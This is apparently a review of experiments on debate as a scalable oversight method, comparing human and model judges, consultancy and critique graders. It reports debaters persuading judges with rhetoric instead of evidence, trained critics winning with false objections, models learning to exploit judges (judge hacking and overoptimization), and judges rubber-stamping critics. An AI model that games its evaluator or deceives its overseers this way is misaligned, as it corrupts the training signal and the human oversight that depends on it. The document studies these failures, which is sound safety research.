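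Exploration is further from being solved, since nobody can reliably show that a model has not held back. Stability is also untested. Kenton and colleagues used short exchanges about a complete solution, with no tree of subclaims to test for stability. Guan and Hou's debates had subclaims, but they were too incoherent for such a test.

Both experiments used language models instead of people as judges, on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge important differences between their weak judge and people overseeing a superhuman system. The safety case depends on how often people would make the same mistake on a question that nobody can check, and a judge's accuracy on mathematics gives little idea of that.

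No developer is publicly known to keep training a deployed model through debate either. The obstacles are mostly engineering and cost, so a developer could probably do it with existing methods. But the extra training would help only if the judge's verdicts were already worth learning from.

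## Experiments with human judges

Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, but the judge in their own experiment was a small neural network. Researchers found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions.

### Short debates and long ones

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran those tests in 2022 with QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used for training. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, each side argued for its answer once. In *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, the sides could also respond to each other once. The judges could look at the passage for 90 seconds. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment.

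In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest some reasons for the earlier result. Judges may have learned more from skimming the passage than from the arguments, and debaters who knew that the exchange would soon stop risked less by lying. Their own experiment, at New York University, changed both conditions. The judge saw only short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, and could always ask for another round.

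Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. In consultancy, one person argued for a randomly chosen answer, with twice the space per turn. In both formats, judges could question whoever was arguing. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 as the debaters and consultant.

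| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The judge's score is log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.3 or worse. Judges averaged better than −1 only in debates between people. In the other three conditions, they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time but would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at once.

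When humans argued the cases, judges were correct 10 percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04), and debate sessions were about a third shorter. Much of the difference in accuracy seems to arise because a dishonest consultant can leave out evidence that an opposing debater would have a reason to present. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant.

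Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 argued. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). It was also a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Michael and colleagues expect debate to outperform consultancy as models become more persuasive. They base this on a comparison of skilled students with a single 2023 model, and the two differed in more than skill. However, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later found that people judging language models also made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy.

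The researchers could not fully control the comparison between formats. They started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy format only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. A more important limitation for training is that the students may not have found the best dishonest strategies. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, so more skilled debaters might raise accuracy. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and reinforcement learning could search for winning lies much longer than any student would.

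Michael and colleagues recommend that future debates stay in free text, with a verdict on the whole transcript. Debates in the theoretical work use trees of subclaims instead. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) published *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### Judges who start with an opinion

Because the stories were fictional, judges began 91% of the New York debates between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. People who oversee an AI system will often already have a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people online who held either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it.

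Debate helped judges with mainstream views most, by up to 15.2 points. Skeptical judges, whose beliefs most needed correcting, improved from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, which has no opponent. The 4.7-point difference between their final scores is not statistically significant, and the debate group started 2.7 points ahead.

Help with judging can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments with simple oversight procedures, and neither procedure had an overall advantage. In the main experiment, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

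Carro and colleagues chose their judges so that about half started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research rather than restricting an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters were likely to know more than the judges, but they had no text that the judges lacked.

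The experiment collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. The main result was that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) in the condition where one person read a debate and then answered the disputed question. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people who gave 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after it. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

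This is good evidence that people changed their minds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started well below 50%, so it had more errors to correct. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, which could easily happen by chance in groups this small. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing, so a model trained on such verdicts would receive a very noisy reward.

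Carro and colleagues found two ways to get better verdicts. The first was having small groups vote after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence. This raised accuracy to 65.3%, from 45.8% before the debate, though the figure comes from recombining the answers of judges in other conditions, not from a new group. Discussing the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The second way was keeping only confident verdicts. In the pooled debate data, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 75.0% among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train on those alone, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of the judging it had paid for.

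### Persuasion without evidence

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measures how far people fall for well-known tactics that debaters could use for judge hacking. The researchers had language models argue over four detective stories with known culprits. Each debate lasted six turns, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four tactics: anchoring (letting an early piece of information dominate what follows), padding, fallacious reasoning or jargon. Each of 369 people read one of the resulting 68 debates and named the guilty suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for getting it right.

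The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers assigned each tactic to honest and dishonest sides alike, so the shift came from the tactic rather than from which side was right. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to establish its effect. Only about 30% of judges could say which side was using a tactic. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, so noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it.

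The 8.6 points are the effect of rhetoric selected for persuasiveness, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. Training would also select for whatever sways a judge, but over many more attempts and without a limit of four tactics. But the researchers told the debaters to use these tactics, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them.

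Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side went first in every version of two mystery stories and second in every version of the other two, so some of what the researchers call an order effect may be due to the first two stories being easier. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, even though both sides were told not to invent facts.

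### Missing information and missing skill

Hiding the story serves the same purpose as hiding the image did in the 2018 experiment. It is convenient because the experimenters know the right answer and the judge almost certainly doesn't. The design can show whether opposing debaters bring out the decisive evidence from a source too long for the judge to read. In the New York experiment, human debaters did this while revealing only 3.5% of the story on average. A person supervising a model that has read thousands of documents is in a similar position to the judge.

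The judge in these experiments lacks information that the debaters can supply. If the dispute is about why a character abandoned her ship, the honest debater can quote the sentence in which she explains herself, and anyone who can read it can settle the matter. In a dispute about a mathematical proof, the judge may have every line and still not know whether line 40 follows from line 39. Quoting line 40 won't give the judge the skill to assess it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to gaps in reasoning or persuasive ability.

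*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test debate with judges who were less skilled than the models. People who had never programmed tried to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from language models that debated or acted as consultants. The researchers dropped the experiment after two pilots, chiefly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Even an unskilled judge has little need of an opponent to expose a lie that is argued incompetently, so the failure is not much evidence against debate.

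Carro and colleagues came closer by hiding nothing, but their judges mainly lacked facts, and answering the questions did not require long chains of reasoning. Their judges also had no highlighted quotations showing which claims were genuine. This may be one reason they did so much worse than the New York judges, who also had practice, feedback after every session and the chance to ask questions.

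The tasks that motivate debate often involve both kinds of gap. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, which is hard to grade without understanding the science. Giving the grader all the underlying data would not solve that problem, and the New York result, the strongest in favor of debate with human judges, offers little guidance on how to solve it.

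### From hundreds of verdicts to a training run

Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on each new debate because the policy keeps changing. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has 1,000 steps with 1,000 debates in each. Judges in the detective experiment received $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, so a million such sessions would take about 250,000 hours and cost $4.5 million before bonuses. A frontier developer could afford that, but the judges' verdicts were right about half the time.

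Better verdicts are much scarcer. Michael and colleagues needed about seven months to collect 413 sessions from their trained participants, and at that rate a million would take roughly 1,400 years. Even with more judges, the developer would need a steady supply of questions that are new to each one, because a judge must not know the answer beforehand and becomes more familiar with a subject while working on it. In the New York experiment, nobody could judge more than one question about the same story.

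This is why the safety case by Buhl and colleagues has a model simulate the human judge. Researchers already use models in place of human judges in experiments, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). This also lets them collect far more judgments. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from language models, but the models did not respond to debate as the people had.

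| Model judge, with no belief planted | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models probably knew the relevant facts from their training data, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy. To make them more like the human judges, Carro and colleagues also wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from about 50% to 60% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's did not improve. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 given a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned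 point of view but to revise it if they met strong reasons, so some may have been playing a part instead of weighing the arguments.

A model judge can be at least as accurate as a person. In the COVID-19 experiments by Rahman and colleagues, language models with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. Given these results, we cannot assume that a gain measured in people will appear in whichever model replaces them.

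Michael and colleagues propose training the replacement judge on human verdicts, and collecting more of them as the debaters improve so that the debaters can't keep exploiting its mistakes. Carro and colleagues used already-trained models as judges, so their mixed results do not test this plan. The plan could still fail if the judge is about as capable as the debaters, because it may learn to predict the human verdict from its own knowledge and give little weight to the arguments. The debaters would then gain almost nothing by arguing better, and the judge's verdicts would not be useful on questions it could not already answer.

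## Experiments with language-model judges and simpler graders

An alternative to debate before a model judge is the simpler grader used in ordinary RLAIF, which sees only the answer. In experiments with finished models, debate sometimes gives better verdicts than this grader, mainly when the critic is much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of the gain comes from the critic's first message, so a developer could get most of it without the rest of the debate.

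### Four ways to grade an answer

Suppose a model has written a program for a coding problem, and a weaker model has to judge whether the program is correct. The judge can have different amounts of help.

- **Answer only.** The judge reads the problem and the program. This is the closest of the four to ordinary RLAIF.
- **One-sided defense.** The judge also reads the proposer's explanation of why the program works. This is consultancy.
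- **One critique.** The judge reads the program and a single message from a critic, which might give an input that makes the program fail.
- **Full debate.** The proposer and the critic also exchange further speeches before the judge decides.

Most research compares debate with consultancy, in which a single persuasive advocate can make the judge less accurate than it would be with no help. A developer that uses an answer-only grader therefore needs a different comparison. Some experiments also measure how often the judge alone picks the right answer from two options. This is close to answer-only grading and is a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy.

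### When the judge can see everything

Early experiments hid the evidence from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a QuALITY story and argue for opposite answers over three rounds, while a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Model judges, which saw only the arguments and quotations, chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. A judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the story.

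Much of that help seems to have come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues also tested debates with only arguments and debates with only quotations. Compared with debates that had both, judges did worse with arguments alone, since the dishonest side could lie more easily, and much better with quotations alone. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds of debate, and a weak judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got significantly worse after the second.

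The most encouraging result for training came from best-of-N sampling, in which debaters wrote several versions of each argument and kept the one that a stand-in for the judge rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Choosing among 16 arguments puts far less pressure on a judge than a long training run would, though.

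Debate lost its advantage when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten benchmarks, and debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of them. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, reading the debates did not improve the judge's answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments.

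In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared tasks with and without hidden information on a larger scale, using nine tasks and about five million model calls. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judges were another copy and three weaker models. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though every judge did best when it could read the article directly.

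On text questions where the judge saw the same information as the debaters, debate beat consultancy but did not always beat the judge answering alone. Compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Increasing the number of debate turns from one to three had no significant effect. Best-of-4 sampling didn't help much either, which Kenton and colleagues took as a mildly bad sign for training.

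These models are now old, and Kenton and colleagues suggested that their judges had little training in judging debates. The question remains open because newer judges also gave mixed results when Carro and colleagues tested them with nothing hidden.

### Whether consultancy is too easy to beat

In the main comparisons by Khan and Kenton, the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed letting the consultant choose its answer and rewarding it for convincing the judge. If true answers are easier to argue for, a consultant trained this way should learn to give them.

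Roger's argument is clearest when the judge is noisy. Suppose the judge rates arguments for right answers at 0.6 on average and arguments for wrong answers at 0.5, but any single rating can be off by much more than 0.1. A debate compares two ratings, so the right side wins only slightly more than half the time. A trained consultant can learn from many ratings that true answers get higher ratings on average, and give a true answer every time. The example assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not an opponent's argument is next to it, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic.

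A researcher involved in earlier debate experiments defended the random assignment in a reply to the post. When a consultant is usually right, a judge can score well just by believing the consultant, so making the consultant right half the time makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each method. The researcher added that a model trained by debate would also choose its own answer, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and open debate. Roger agreed that debate would then have the same benefits.

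Another commenter objected to the assumption that an argument's format doesn't affect how convincing it is. A capable model can argue plausibly that √3 is rational and also that it is irrational. A weak judge who sees only one argument may accept it, but has a better chance of judging correctly when the two sides answer each other. Roger agreed that this would probably favor debate for very capable models, but thought experiments would have to show when it starts to matter.

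In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time when it could pick which answer to argue for on text questions with nothing hidden. Judges believed a lone consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Debate was no more accurate overall than open consultancy, and it was less accurate with weaker judges. But a judge that believes right and wrong answers equally often provides no training signal. These results suggest that critics of assigned consultancy are right that it is too easy for debate to beat, and that its defenders are right that open consultancy can score well without any real supervision.

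### Five pairs of newer models

The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids the first problem by using open consultancy, and it tests all four graders. The proposer writes an answer, and the critic reads it and decides whether to agree. In full debate, they then write two rounds of speeches, neither seeing the other's speech from the same round. The judge sees the whole problem and labels the answer right or wrong.

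The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers could check the judge's labels against hidden tests for the programming problems and answer grids for the puzzles.

They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong answers. For right answers, F1 is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of right answers the judge accepts, b is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and c is the number of right answers it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for wrong answers, calculated the same way. A perfect judge scores 1, and the gains below are in points, each worth 0.01.

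| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
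| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three pairs and had no detectable effect on the other two, though the experiment could have missed gains of a few points there. In those three pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than with consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that broke the program. Accepting fewer wrong answers is valuable for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, which does more harm than withholding a reward for a right one.

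Claude Opus 4.5 benefited differently. When it saw only the answer, it tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself. After it read one critique, its acceptance rate rose by 33 points for correct answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether the critic offers a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic classifies answers better than the judge can from the answer alone and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and in the weaker Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better.

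A critic that is better at checking answers than at producing them may still not help the judge. In all five pairs, the larger model solved 60% to 74% of problems but could correctly classify 76% to 91% of answers. Two of the pairs still showed no benefit, and in those the larger model had no advantage over the judge.

To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked anything out itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the reviewed verdicts after consultancy, 31% after a full debate and 16% after a single critique. The small Qwen judge also checked less when a critic was present. Both tended to summarize the critic's message and treat it as evidence. In the pairs that benefited, judges checked at least 78% of the time under every format.

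This explanation rests on five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. There is also reason to doubt how independent the better judges were. In a June 2026 update to their online write-up, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the gap, but the researchers say judges were probably often rubber-stamping the critic, which a judge can do even while writing out a check.

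If the judge mostly copies a better classifier, a developer could use that classifier as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the coding problems by giving the same transcripts to a copy of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model that had served as critic. They also tried a simpler prompt that didn't tell the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and build its own checks. The table gives macro-F1 for each combination of judge and prompt.

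| Judge and prompt | Answer only | One-sided defense | One critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The debate scores barely move, while the simpler graders catch up. Under the original prompt, one critique raised the smaller judge's score by 18.5 points over the answer alone. Switching to the larger judge brought 14 of those points with no critic at all. Even the prompt mattered a lot, because the smaller judge seems to have followed the skeptical instructions by inventing counterexamples, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes, and overruling correct answers. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, full debate beat consultancy by only 1.9 points,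 which is not statistically significant. (The simpler prompt is not better for every model. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four formats, partly because the judge produced more badly formatted verdicts.)

One critique still added about 5 points for the larger judge. That gain might justify the extra computing power, although a developer would want to know whether the same computing power would do more good elsewhere. Elasky and colleagues gave the smaller judges a second consultant with its own answer and defense, but the judges still did worse than with debate, which rules out extra advocacy as the explanation for debate's advantage. This result does not show how an answer-only judge would do with several independent votes, which is probably what a developer would try first.

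The safety argument for keeping the weaker judge is that letting a strong model grade its own copies assumes it is already trustworthy. But for a developer choosing a reward today, a stronger grader is an obvious alternative to debate.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) also found that the judge's ability matters. Models of varying strength debated and judged questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. Models with greater general ability, as measured by Elo ratings (a scoring system borrowed from chess), were better judges but no more successful as debaters. For a model 400 points above its overseer, a gap at which the stronger player normally wins about 91% of the time, the paper estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. This assumes that models of intermediate strength can help, each overseeing the next. The estimate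 for finding backdoors hidden in code was only 10%. These figures favor debate over other oversight games, but they include no comparison with an answer-only grader.

### Debate against the answer-only grader

The June update by Elasky and colleagues added olympiad mathematics, bringing the total to eight combinations of task and model pair. The last column gives full debate's lead in these results, in points of macro-F1, over the answer-only grader, which is the grader closest to ordinary RLAIF.

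| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer only | One-sided defense | One critique | Full debate | Debate's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 18.7 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 15.2 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 4.9 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | −0.4 |
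| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | −5.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 17.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 1.0 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes for debate over consultancy, but debate leads the answer-only grader by more than a point in only four. The exception is gpt-oss on mathematics, where debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points only because the proposer's defense had lowered the judge's score below what it got from the answer alone. The defense had this effect in all three mathematics rows. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that judges, especially weaker ones, were much more likely to agree with a wrong answer after a one-sided defense. Some of debate's apparent benefit in mathematics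 therefore comes from correcting errors caused by the one-sided defense, which an ordinary grader never sees.

The three large leads are more reliable. In those rows, even a single critique beat the answer alone by 14 to 18.5 points, and each difference is statistically significant. Two of the three come from ARC-AGI-2, where the judges could solve few puzzles themselves and had much less knowledge than the critics. The third is the Qwen coding result, which shrinks to 3.6 to 10.1 points with a better prompt, a stronger judge or both.

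These results show no overall advantage for full debate over a single critique. Full debate scored higher in four rows and lower in the other four. In the pairs that benefited in the original experiments, the two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest grading finished models with a shorter procedure, consisting of an answer, a critique and a verdict.

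This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which more rounds let a limited judge settle harder questions. But that benefit depends on debaters who know how to use the extra rounds, and nobody had trained these models to do so. Elasky and colleagues leave open the possibility that rebuttals would help in training.

### Whether the score favors debate

In a comment on the write-up, Julian Michael, first author of the New York experiment with human judges, worried that debate might score higher on macro-F1 for reasons other than better judgment. Macro-F1 tends to be higher when a judge accepts and rejects answers about equally often. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random, one accepting half of them and the other accepting 90%. Both are right half the time, but the first gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second about 0.40. A critic that merely makes the judge less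 inclined to accept answers could therefore raise debate's score without helping the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy has the opposite problem, because consultancy makes judges agree too readily and most of the answers are right. They gave the example of a judge that always agrees with a proposer who is right 60.8% of the time. Its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378. The lower score seems fairer, since the judge has told nobody anything. (Elasky and colleagues present this as what happened with Opus under consultancy, but their own table gives that pair 0.615, so it is safer to treat it as a hypothetical case.)

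They then checked how much of the gain could come from a change in how often the judge accepted answers. On the coding problems, the larger Qwen pair's judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges that accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, while the measured gain was 14 points.

They also calculated Youden's J, which is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that guesses at random scores zero, whatever its acceptance rate. Debate's gain over consultancy was significant on this measure in all five cases they had counted as successes. If the proposer in training earns 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, J is how much more reward a right answer earns, on average, than a wrong one.

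Debate's gains over consultancy also appear in plain accuracy, though their size depends on the metric. Accuracy improved significantly in the same five cases, by about 11 points in each of the two logic pairs, 7.6 in code, 5.0 for gpt-oss in mathematics and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, where macro-F1 rose by 15.5 points. The update gives only macro-F1 for the answer-only grader, which matters more to a developer.

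### A critic that is free to agree

Michael's second objection was that this critic could say the answer was correct, whereas a debater normally has to oppose the other side. To Michael, it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. Elasky and colleagues agree that their format is not adversarial. They chose it partly to match open consultancy, in which nobody has to defend an answer they believe is wrong.

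The 2018 rules also let debaters agree, but gave them opposed rewards. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, no model received a reward, and how readily the critic objected depended on its prompt and earlier training. "Assisted grader" describes these results better than "debate", especially when the judge reads only one critique.

When the critics erred, they usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than inventing an objection. On one olympiad problem about sharing candy among 25 students, the proposer wrongly answered 300, and the critic declared the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. A critic assigned to oppose the answer would at least have had to look for a flaw.

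Every critic in these experiments came from the same model family as its judge, and another commenter pointed out that the two could share blind spots. A critic from a different family might notice more, but a judge might find it easier to follow arguments from a model that reasons as it does. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely effect and said they would test pairs from different families.

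They also hope to train models with both a zero-sum game and a less adversarial one. In the less adversarial game, one side gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both lose if the answer is wrong, and neither gains anything if it is right. A critic could then accept a correct answer without giving up a reward it might have won with a false objection. But if the judge can't tell that an agreed answer is wrong, the two models can settle on the same mistake without being penalized, much as Irving and colleagues feared. Making the critic oppose every answer is also risky. Kenton and colleagues warn, based on Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment, that an unconstrained critic may learn to hack the judge, a risk that can be measured only through training.

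## What happens when the judge's verdict is the training reward

Researchers who trained debaters found that a critic can learn to win with false objections, and that the proposer can still improve when this happens. Both effects occur because training rewards a model for the judge's verdict, regardless of why the judge reached it.

### How a fairly good judge becomes a bad reward

Training reinforces the answers the judge favors, including those it favors by mistake. After enough training, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

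Suppose that when training starts, 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but have some feature that impresses the judge, such as a confident claim to have checked every step. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the impressive wrong ones. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

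| Rounds of training | Right answers | Impressive wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 57% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 81% |
| 20 | 66% | 34% | 85% |
| 30 | 26% | 74% | 91% |

The judge does not change during training. At the start, its worst mistake affected one answer in a hundred, so it would hardly have affected the result of a judge accuracy test. A developer without an answer key sees only the last column, which looks like steady progress, and cannot tell that training should have stopped around round 4.

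*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language-model judges without special training were easy to exploit through reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and that ordinary wrong solutions were enough to fool them.

A critic could stop this process by pointing out what is wrong with the impressive answers. If that cut their acceptance rate from 95% to 30%, the model would learn to stop giving such answers. But training also reinforces the critic's false objections whenever they lead to a rejection.

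### Early training runs with assigned answers

In a 2023 research update from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train language models through debate. The debaters started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 and argued about QuALITY passages that the judge could not see. Each defended an assigned answer, and neither saw the other's argument because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. A debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, so one side gained exactly what the other lost.

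Later versions of the debater generally beat earlier ones, so training made the model more persuasive. While training the debaters, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 steps. A judge with similar training that never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the arguments were useful. But there was no strong sign that better debaters made the judge more accurate. The gain came from training the judge with an answer key, which a developer would not have for the tasks debate is meant for. Radhakrishnan suggested training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and using it on a new task.

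Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find that training the debaters helped the judge. They also used QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see and assigned each debater an answer to defend. The debaters were Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier experiments. Before fine-tuning, the judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

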